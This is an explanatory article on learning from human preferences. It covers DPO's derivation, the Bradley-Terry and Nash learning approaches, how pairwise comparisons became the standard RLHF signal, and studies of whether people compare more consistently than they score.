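Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) showed in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of a probability distribution over outputs, plus a constant. In a small test with 32,768 simulated comparisons, their reward model recovered the shape of the distribution that had generated the choices. A language model policy is also a probability distribution over outputs, so it can supply the reward without a separate reward model.

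DPO starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π_ref. For one prompt x, the goal is to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the sum covers every possible answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). This policy takes the reference model's probabilities, raises them for answers with high rewards, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Substituting it into the goal gives

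J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / π*(y|x))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from π*, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model. With 50,000 possible word fragments at each step, there are about 10^470 different answers that are 100 fragments long. But the formula for π* can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

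r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β ln(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β ln(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and uses this difference as the gap in the cross-entropy loss. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the chosen answer twice as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely. The gap is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½) = 0.693. The predicted probability of the choice is then 2/3, and the loss is 0.405. Computing the loss takes four probabilities, two from each language model.

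The cancellation fails with a single answer. If a judge gives an answer a 5 and the developer sets r(x, y) to 5, the unknown β ln Z(x) stays in the equation. KTO, a later method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, uses an estimated reference point instead. Comparing answers to different prompts doesn't remove the term either, because Z depends on the prompt.

However, Z(x) also cancels if someone scores two answers to the same prompt separately, say as 6 and 3, and a developer trains the policy to match the difference of 3. DPO made pairs of answers convenient for a mathematical reason, which is no evidence that people are better at comparing than at scoring.

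DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. If one answer wins every time, the loss keeps widening the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes ineffective. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a variant called identity preference optimization, which replaces the cross-entropy loss with a squared error so that the penalty still works in such cases.

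### Is the Bradley-Terry model needed?

The model assumes that a single score for each answer explains everyone's choices, so preferences must be transitive. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. The model also fixes the size of that majority. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gap in each pair is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and A must beat C 88% of the time.

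Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, which they call order consistency, and may not need the exact probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model meets this requirement, but so does an ordinary classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier approach turns relative feedback into absolute labels, "won" or "lost", and uses the classifier's output as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets, and concluded that the classifier is a workable and more flexible alternative.

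The argument is convincing when a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because stretching the scale doesn't change which answer comes first. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which averages rewards. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, always giving the middle one is as good as tossing a coin between the other two. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the coin toss averages 5 and is much better. Reinforcement learning would train different policies in the two cases.

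### Learning without a single score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score for each answer with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Its predictions don't have to be transitive.

Their main example shows how a group can have circular preferences. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers: one brief, one detailed and one funny. (The labels and percentages are hypothetical, but the structure is theirs.) In the population,

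- 30% of people always prefer the detailed answer to the brief one;
- 35% always prefer the brief answer to the funny one;
- 35% always prefer the funny answer to the detailed one.

Each person chooses at random between any other pair. Overall, the detailed answer beats the brief one 65% of the time, the brief answer beats the funny one 67.5% of the time, and the funny answer beats the detailed one 67.5% of the time.

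A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs gives the brief answer a slightly higher reward than the others. A policy that simply maximises this reward will always give the brief answer, even though people prefer the detailed one in 65% of comparisons between the two. The rewards also depend heavily on which pairs the judges saw. If they had never compared the brief answer with the funny one, the brief answer would have received the lowest reward.

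Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for a game in which two players choose their strategies at the same time. No other policy can win more than half its comparisons against it. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives the brief and detailed answers 35% of the time each and the funny one 30% of the time. In training, the current policy and an opponent each write an answer. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original model. The reward is the probability that people prefer the current policy's answer, so the system still has a number to maximise, but it depends on the opponent.

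Munos and colleagues show that maximising average reward can conflict with winning the most comparisons, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. For example, one policy might always give an answer with a reward of 1, while another gives an answer with a reward of 0 80% of the time and a reward of 10 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2 against 1, but wins only about 42% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the second policy, and Nash learning would favour the first. Which policy is better depends on whether the occasional excellent answer is worth ten times as much as the ordinary one.

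Playing against the toughest opponent is also a pessimistic way to choose a policy, and Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that it is always the right one. They propose repeatedly generating a new answer in response to the current one, favouring answers that people would prefer to it. They prove that their method, Nash learning and standard RLHF all arrive at the same policy if the strength of each preference is the difference between two scores and all three methods include the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. When preferences are only slightly circular, the first step of either their method or Nash learning is nearly the same as RLHF, and the second step makes most of the correction.

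## How did the pairwise choice become the standard signal?

The researchers who first trained agents on comparisons worked on small problems, often with a program in place of the human expert. Researchers applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and to language models in 2019, and by 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to train assistants. In most language-model projects, people gave more detailed answers than "A is better than B", and the developers reduced those answers to a single bit before training.

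### Comparing two-second clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could supervise. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised, using a reward model's predictions as its reward; a person compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour; and the reward model learned from those comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

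Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could pick the left or right clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell". A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the system discarded the pairs people couldn't judge.

The reward model gave every step of a clip its own score, and the clip's score was the sum. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the gap between two sums into a probability, P. Since people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. The predicted probability became

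0.9 P + 0.05

which never falls below 5%. Suppose the reward model scores the left clip 10 points above the right one, and the person presses the wrong key. Without the correction the loss would be 10, and training would pull the two scores strongly together. With the correction the loss is 3.0 and the model hardly changes.

With 700 labels per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as labels from a program that knew the true reward. On one task the human labels worked better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

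Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human labels. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the same learning algorithm did better with human labels than with the game's own score. It rarely overtook another car by chance, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

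In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, and it isn't clear how anyone would. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers judged the clips for these three behaviours themselves, so the results are little evidence of how well an outsider could teach a new one.

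For most of the other tasks, contractors judged the clips, with quite precise instructions. For the one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right or, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which its centre was higher. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. Rules like these make comparisons more consistent, but they would probably have made scores more consistent too.

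The labels were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

### Clips, frames and timing

The researchers also tried replacing clips with single frames in the robotics tasks, and the agents did much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more informative than shorter ones, but less informative per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use clips of about that length.

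The timing of the questions also mattered. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start of training, it captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on and on.

### Testing comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They noticed this especially in the robotics tasks and the new behaviours such as the backflip. However, the paper reports no measurement of this difference. It doesn't report how many people tried both formats or how often they contradicted themselves in either.

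The paper includes an experiment with scores, labelled "target". A program gave the true total reward of a clip instead of saying which of two clips was better, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error, (predicted total − true total)². In the robotics tasks, the agents trained on comparisons did much better than those trained on scores. In the Atari games, the two kinds of feedback gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better.

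This is surprising, because the program's scores contained everything in its comparisons and more. Christiano and colleagues attributed the robotics result to the scale of the rewards, which varied widely. Suppose a clumsy robot earns 1 in one clip and 2 in another, and a skilled one later earns 100. Predicting 90 for the last clip adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the first two adds only 2. Training will therefore mostly reduce the error on the large reward, and the model may never learn which clumsy attempt was better. With comparisons, misordering the two clumsy attempts is penalized as much as misordering two skilled ones. The Atari agents avoided this problem because the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only its sign.

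The scores came from a program that never made a mistake, so the experiment tested which signal is easier to learn from, not whether people compare more consistently than they score. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary rating scales. A scale from 1 to 7 has fixed ends, so one clip can't count for fifty times as much as another, which would largely remove the difficulty with the robotics scores. But people's scores would have problems that the program's did not, such as drifting standards.

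### A few hundred bits an hour

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, including several of the same people, soon called comparisons an inefficient way to get information from people, who provide only a few hundred bits an hour (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They allowed for 750 labels an hour, so the full set of 6,800 labels for one game took about nine hours.

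A comparison also doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. A clip worth 10 gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against a clip worth 100. The reward model can learn that 100 is much more than 11 only from other pairs that involve rewards in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, the labels failed to convey how much more the game rewards rescuing a full load of divers than shooting enemies.

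Ibarz and colleagues kept the comparisons and added recordings of an expert playing. The agent first imitated the expert and then improved through comparisons. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely finds any reward by chance, comparisons alone led to no progress.

A program judged the pairs in most of their experiments, but they also hired contractors, who mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. The assumption that 10% of answers are random was therefore a little optimistic, since random answers are right half the time and would produce only about 5% mistakes. Errors at the contractors' rate had little effect on performance in most games but severely reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

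People also used comparisons to coach the agent, much as trainers had with praise and scolding. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the reward model learned to sometimes favor dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive.

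### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from games to text. The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters saw a piece of text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. Showing four at once saved reading time, as it later did for InstructGPT.

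The whole choice went into the loss, which compares the winner with all four options at once:

loss = −ln [e^r(chosen) / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)]

If the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the rater picks the first, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. This is only the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, because the rater does not rank the other three. The first language models trained this way used choices among four, which carry up to two bits each, rather than binary preferences.

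Ziegler and colleagues explain in a footnote why they didn't ask for scores. In early experiments, people asked for a number had struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on artificial tasks had shown comparisons to be "almost as useful". They give no figures and claim only that comparisons were easier to collect and lost a little information.

People often disagreed about which option was best. Two of the researchers picked the same option about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The hired raters matched the researchers' choices 38% of the time on cheerful stories and 46% on Reddit summaries. The summarising models, trained on 60,000 labels, mostly copied whole sentences from the original. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

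Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by working more closely with the raters. They paid raters by the hour, trained them on examples, and discussed difficult cases with them in a chat room. They also reduced the number of summaries in each comparison from four to two. A rater first read the summaries without the Reddit post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The rater then compared them on a nine-point scale, from confident that A was better to confident that B was.

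The loss was the standard one for pairs, and the only part of a rater's judgment it used was which response won. Suppose one rater is certain that A is better and another only leans towards A. If the reward model scores A one point above B in both cases, both judgments produce a loss of 0.313 and have the same influence on training.

The researchers did use the confidence ratings to check their reward models. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which the rater could be expected to agree with them 80% of the time, and they chose between reward models using only test answers above that level. Leaving the less confident answers out of the training data made the reward model less accurate, so these answers were still useful for training, though less so than confident ones.

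For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected the most detailed answers. A labeller first gave each output a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. The researchers dropped the ties before training, and the loss used neither the scores nor the yes-or-no answers.

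The labellers had therefore scored every output before they compared any. Even if people find comparing easier than scoring, these labellers didn't benefit, because they had to do both.

When the researchers split the rankings into pairs and shuffled them all into one dataset, each output could appear in as many as eight pairs. The reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of general patterns. The researchers solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together. The model then had to process each output only once, and it became better at predicting choices it hadn't seen.

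At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons during conversations. At every turn, a crowdworker chatting with the model saw two possible replies and marked which was better and how strongly they preferred it. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the project collected roughly 160,000 in total.

In about a quarter of them, the workers were trying to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply. This made the conversations increasingly harmful, and the researchers later advised others to have people choose the better reply instead.

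Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing, without checking their choices. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In Stiennon's project, which trained its raters, agreement was 77% on the set of summaries the researchers had checked most.

### What reached the loss

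| Project | What people saw | What they entered | What reached the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips | Left, right, tie or "can't tell" | The winner, or half a win each for a tie |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | A text and four outputs | The best of the four | The best of the four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | A post and two summaries | Confidence on a nine-point scale | The winner |
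| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | A prompt and four to nine outputs | A score and yes-or-no labels for each, then a ranking | The winner of each pair, without ties |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | A conversation and two replies | The better or more harmful reply, and how strongly | The winner, without the weakest preferences |

The questions asked of raters changed from one project to the next, but the last three projects used essentially the same loss. Stiennon's team found it better to keep doubtful answers, while Anthropic's team dropped the weakest preferences.

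Later descriptions of the data also omitted the discarded information. Eight months after Anthropic's first paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022) described the same data as a prompt, a pair of responses and a label for the response the worker had judged more helpful or more harmful. Someone who read only the later paper would think the workers had made a simple choice.

### Why the pairwise choice stuck

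The only reason these papers give for preferring comparisons to scores is that people find comparisons easier to make consistently. They offer little evidence for this. Christiano's and Ziegler's teams reported their own experience without figures, and Stiennon and colleagues cited a paper on evaluating chatbots.

Developers may have asked for comparisons because they are easy to make, but ease doesn't explain why they discarded details they had already collected. Anthropic's crowdworkers entered the strength of each preference, and Anthropic then ignored it. Bai and colleagues give no reason for this.

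The simplicity of the loss is a more likely explanation for this step, though this is an inference. A binary loss needs only the winner, so it works with rankings, graded preferences and plain choices. To use the grades, developers would have to decide how much larger the reward gap should be for "much better" than for "slightly better", and whether two people mean the same thing by those words. Stiennon's team had reason to doubt that they do, since it calculated a separate confidence threshold for each rater. The binary loss avoids both questions, and the difference between two rewards still has a clear meaning. Bai and colleagues found that when their helpfulness model scored one reply a point above another, people preferred the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

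Imitation is the best documented of the other explanations. Christiano's team says it follows the approach of Akrour and colleagues and collects feedback much as Wilson and colleagues did. Ziegler's paper follows Christiano's, Stiennon's follows Ziegler's, and InstructGPT follows both Ziegler's and Stiennon's. The projects also shared authors. Paul Christiano was an author of all four OpenAI papers, including the one with DeepMind, and Dario Amodei was an author of the first three and of Anthropic's paper. The agreement between these projects is therefore weaker evidence in favor of comparisons than five independent decisions would have been.

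Other teams used absolute ratings, and their work shows that ratings were a workable option at the time. According to Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues trained a summarising model in 2019 with a reward learned from human ratings of about 2,500 summaries, and people preferred its summaries to those of a model trained on a standard automatic measure. Bai and colleagues mention that the developers of LaMDA, a Google chatbot described in 2022, also collected absolute ratings, but used them without reinforcement learning.

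InstructGPT's success probably persuaded many developers to use pairwise comparisons. Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Other companies now had a method that worked, and copying it was safer than testing each part. However, the result didn't show that comparisons were better than scores, because the researchers didn't also train a model on the 1-to-7 scores they had collected.

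Public data then made the format easy to reuse. Stiennon's team released 64,832 comparisons, and Anthropic released its helpfulness data in the hope that sharing such datasets would become standard practice. Collecting the summary data had taken thousands of hours of raters' time, so a research group with little money had good reason to start from existing data and choose a method that fitted it. The releases are documented, but their influence on later developers is an inference.

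DPO also appeared too late to have influenced any of these projects, but it gave developers who already had pairs a simpler way to use them and a reason to collect more.

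## Are people more consistent when they compare than when they score?

Researchers still repeat the claim that people compare more consistently than they score, although those who made comparisons the standard published almost no measurements that test it. In June 2026, Koriyama and Liang wrote that preferences are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores, and supported this by noting that the designers of widely used alignment methods had argued the same. Kaufmann and colleagues say comparisons involve less bias, inconsistency and subjectivity, citing 2015 work by Yannakakis and Martínez on how people report their emotions.

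Researchers can test this by measuring inter-rater reliability (how far different people agree with each other) or intra-rater reliability (how far one person agrees with their own earlier answers). If the right answer is known, they can count mistakes. The best evidence favours comparing, but by less than the most striking published figures suggest, and the advantage is smallest for text.

### Thurstone and Miller

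The psychologist Louis Thurstone designed his 1927 model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry, for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the seriousness of a crime, and called it a "law of comparative judgment". It attributes inconsistent choices to variation within a person, whose impression of the same thing is stronger at some moments than at others. If the impressions vary normally around typical values, q,

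P(A over B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* described a limit on absolute judgement. Listeners heard tones one at a time and identified each by a number. They rarely made mistakes with two or three different tones, but often mixed them up when there were more than about six. People can tell apart tones that are much closer in pitch when they hear one right after the other.

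Miller's limit is a weaker argument against scores than it looks, because six distinguishable levels carry about 2.6 bits, while a binary preference carries at most one. The limit also applies to things that differ in only one respect, and Miller noted that people do better with things that vary in several, as chatbot answers do. Comparisons have limits too, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) cites Miller among the reasons for not asking people to compare many items at once. It mentions a recommended maximum of seven, while InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine.

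Raters also use the same scoring scale differently. One rater is generous, another avoids both ends, and a third becomes stricter during the afternoon. A score can also depend on what came just before it, as it did for the trainers of the virtual dog. In 2005 the psychologists Stewart, Brown and Chater argued that people identify a tone largely by comparing it with the previous one.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

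Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Mechanical Turk with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person to a version that asked for numbers or one that put the same questions into pairs. In one task, some people typed the number of miles between San Francisco and Austin, while others chose which of two pairs of cities was farther apart.

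The other tasks were to estimate how much of a box a circle filled, guess people's ages from photographs, judge the pitch of piano notes, count the misspelled words in a paragraph, rate how relevant images were to the search term "Internet", and rate taglines for a product.

To make the two versions comparable, the researchers turned the numbers into choices. If someone typed 900 miles for one question and 1,200 for the next, this counted as choosing the second. A tie counted as half an error. The images and taglines had no correct answers, so for those tasks "error" means the share of answers on which people disagreed.

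The researchers later revised the results. In each cell of the table, the figure for comparing comes first and the figure for scoring second. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Errors, 2014 | Errors, revised | Time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
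| Image relevance | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Misspelled words | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

The revised figures come from the 2015 paper, and Shah and colleagues' 2016 journal version repeats them. Neither paper explains the changes where it reports the results. The largest gap, for city distances, fell from 29 percentage points to 3, and comparing became slightly worse than scoring for taglines. Two of the times also changed. In the 2014 figures, scoring distances took 305 seconds and comparing paragraphs for misspellings took 144. The revised figures give 144 seconds for scoring distances, so the change may correct a mix-up between columns, though this is a guess.

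Comparing still produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the gap was wide only for circles and piano notes. People can take in two circles at a glance or hear two notes in a row. With about 50 people per version, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The two text tasks, misspellings and taglines, showed the least benefit, and they most resemble rating chatbot answers.

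The times also don't clearly show that comparing is faster. People finished the comparison version in roughly half to three quarters of the time they needed for the scoring version. But if each question appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many answers, and a single answer took about as long in either format.

### Why scores lost the order

Researchers can turn scores into choices, so asking people for an order directly should never work better than deriving it from their scores. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to confirm this, because processing data cannot add information to it.

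The argument would hold if people compared things by scoring each one in their heads and checking which score was higher, but Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't. Someone can see that one circle is bigger than another without knowing that it fills 35% of its box, and having to produce that number adds a step where they can make mistakes.

Some raters being more generous than others can't explain the result, because the researchers derived each ordering from two scores by the same person. If a rater adds 10 to every score, the difference between any two stays the same. The extra errors must have another source, such as the difficulty of choosing a number, a standard that shifts between questions, or ties.

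A hypothetical calculation shows how the errors build up. Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the two scores contains both errors, so its standard deviation is

√(2² + 2²) = 2.83

and A gets the higher score with probability Φ(1/2.83), or 64%. If a direct comparison has a single error with a standard deviation of 1.5, the person picks A with probability Φ(1/1.5), or 75%.

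The comparison can be noisier than a single score and still order the pair better, as long as its noise stays below 2.83, which is √2 times the noise in a score. In the journal version, Shah and colleagues infer from the seven tasks that the noise in a comparison is typically below this √2 limit.

However, considering only one pair makes comparisons look better than they are. Scoring ten items gives an order for all 45 pairs among them, each with some chance of error, while ten comparisons cover only ten pairs, and the researcher has to infer the other 35.

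### How much less noisy must comparisons be?

Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives better estimates of quality after pooling many judgements. They compared the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method when the true qualities are as unfavourable as they can be. Their theorem covers d items with qualities between −B and B, and n judgements spread evenly over the items or pairs. Errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of σ_c for a score and σ_o for a comparison. If n is large enough, the risk per item with scores is

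d σ_c² / n

and the risk with comparisons lies between

0.0008 κ d σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) d σ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)).

The estimation error depends on the number of items, d, and the number of judgements, n, in the same way for both formats, even though each comparison supplies only one bit. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy each format is and how widely the items differ. The factor κ appears because comparisons reveal little about the size of a large gap between items.

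The constants are too loose to give a break-even point. With B = 1 and the comparison noise of 1.5 from the earlier example, κ is about 0.083. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if scores are at least 27 times as noisy, and an advantage for scores only if their noise is less than about a hundredth of the noise in comparisons. Any realistic case falls in between. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work, and Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower bounds. The practical advice from 2014 was to try both formats on a few items whose answers are known and measure the noise, which doesn't require the constants.

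In three of the tasks, the researchers also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen people at a time. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330), while scores were slightly better for misspellings (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons produced a better order in all three. For distances, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores.

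That last figure is hard to reconcile with the revised table. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.085 means that 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. The researchers first published that same error rate for scored distances, then lowered it to 20%. Pooling five people's answers should reduce errors, yet 46% is more than twice the revised rate. The journal version repeats the tau, so the distance results are weak evidence for either format.

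Most of the follow-up paper is about which pairs to compare. If people compare items only in a chain, A with B, then B with C, errors accumulate along it. For a fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case total squared error then grows at least with the cube of the number of items, whereas it grows with the square if people compare every pair. Comparing only some of the pairs works as well as comparing all of them, up to a constant factor, if each item is compared with a few others and no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. In three tasks with 140 people each, comparing all pairs worked best and the chain worked worst. Scores don't require this planning because, at least in principle, they are all on a common scale.

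### Paintings, translations and word lists

In Shah's experiments, different people did the scoring and the comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people do both in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 works, with five specialists for each of three categories. The specialists scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed.

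The researchers then turned each expert's scores into choices, as Shah's team had done. All five experts agreed on 42% of the direct comparisons but only 29% of the choices derived from scores. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the derived choices. Part of this modest gain may come from the five-point scale, which forces many ties, and part from the experts having already studied the paintings once.

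Agreement between the experts' complete rankings shows a similar advantage for comparison (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparison and 0.697 for scoring). This test is less fair because each expert's comparison ranking used about 24 comparisons per painting, while the scoring ranking used one score per painting.

Comparing took about 108 hours in total and scoring about 7, because there were so many pairs. Each judgment took a similar amount of time in both formats, typically 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and 12 to 46 seconds for a single painting.

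Comparing didn't remove the differences between experts. One never called a tie, while another called one for a quarter of the pairs. All of them chose the first painting more than half the time, and up to 70% of the time, which suggests a bias towards that position unless the better paintings happened to come first. When shown 30 of the pairs again, experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time.

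Translations are closer to chatbot answers than paintings are. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song et al., 2025) compared three tasks: marking the errors in one translation, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. Raters agreed with each other more when they saw two translations side by side, and choosing cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. In the second task, raters still had to mark the errors in each translation, as absolute feedback requires. Some of the benefit people attribute to comparing may therefore come from seeing two outputs together, whatever raters record about them.

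Song and colleagues cite several studies in which comparing also made teachers' marking of students' writing more consistent and accurate. In research on search engines, *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2024) cites five studies for the view that preferences improve agreement between assessors. It adds that people often disagree even about whether a result is relevant at all, especially if they aren't experts on the topic.

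Best-worst scaling is a compromise between pairs and full rankings. The rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which determines the order within five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. In 2017 Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared it with a rating scale for judging how positive or negative words and phrases are, and found it more reliable for the same total number of annotations. They measured reliability by checking whether two random halves of the annotations produced similar rankings, so the result applies to pooled judgements, not to each person's consistency.

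### Repairing scores

Developers can make scores more consistent, and a fair test should let them do so. The simplest way is to define each level of the scale. Lambert gives a scale on which a 5 is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", a 4 is correct, clear and useful, and a 3 is acceptable but unremarkable. Raters can still disagree about whether a response is "useful" or "notably helpful". Arabzadeh and Clarke doubt that such definitions can be written to work for every query.

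Examples, or anchors, are more concrete. Zhao and colleagues gave their experts reference paintings for every score level, which they could consult throughout. A rater who checks a painting against an example of a 3 and an example of a 4 is in effect making two comparisons, using the same examples as every other rater. Even so, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may be because they didn't all rate the same paintings.

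Training raters also helps, but not only with scores, since Stiennon's team trained raters who were making comparisons. Developers can detect drift by including the same item twice in a session and checking whether its score changes.

Per-rater normalisation corrects for generous and strict raters after the fact. The developer replaces each score with

z = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

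In a 2018 translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, scores standardised for each rater were the most reliable type of feedback, ahead of pairwise choices. Standardising adjusts for each rater's average score and how widely their scores vary. Suppose a strict rater, whose scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, gives answer A a 4, and a generous rater, whose scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives answer B a 5. B has the higher raw score, but A's standardised score is +1 and B's is −2.

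Normalisation assumes that the raters saw material of similar quality. If a rater seems strict only because they received worse answers, normalisation removes a real difference in quality. It also discards some of the information that makes absolute feedback useful, since every rater's average becomes zero whether the answers were mostly excellent or mostly terrible.

Scores can also improve the results of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, then set the scale using reference paintings whose scores closely agreed. Two statistical methods then gave nearly the same final scores, with an average difference of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without the reference paintings, the average difference was 0.28 points.

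### When the advantage shrinks

The gap between the two items matters a great deal. With the same hypothetical noise as before, the chances of getting the order right are:

| True gap | Two scores | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 53% |
| 1 | 64% | 75% |
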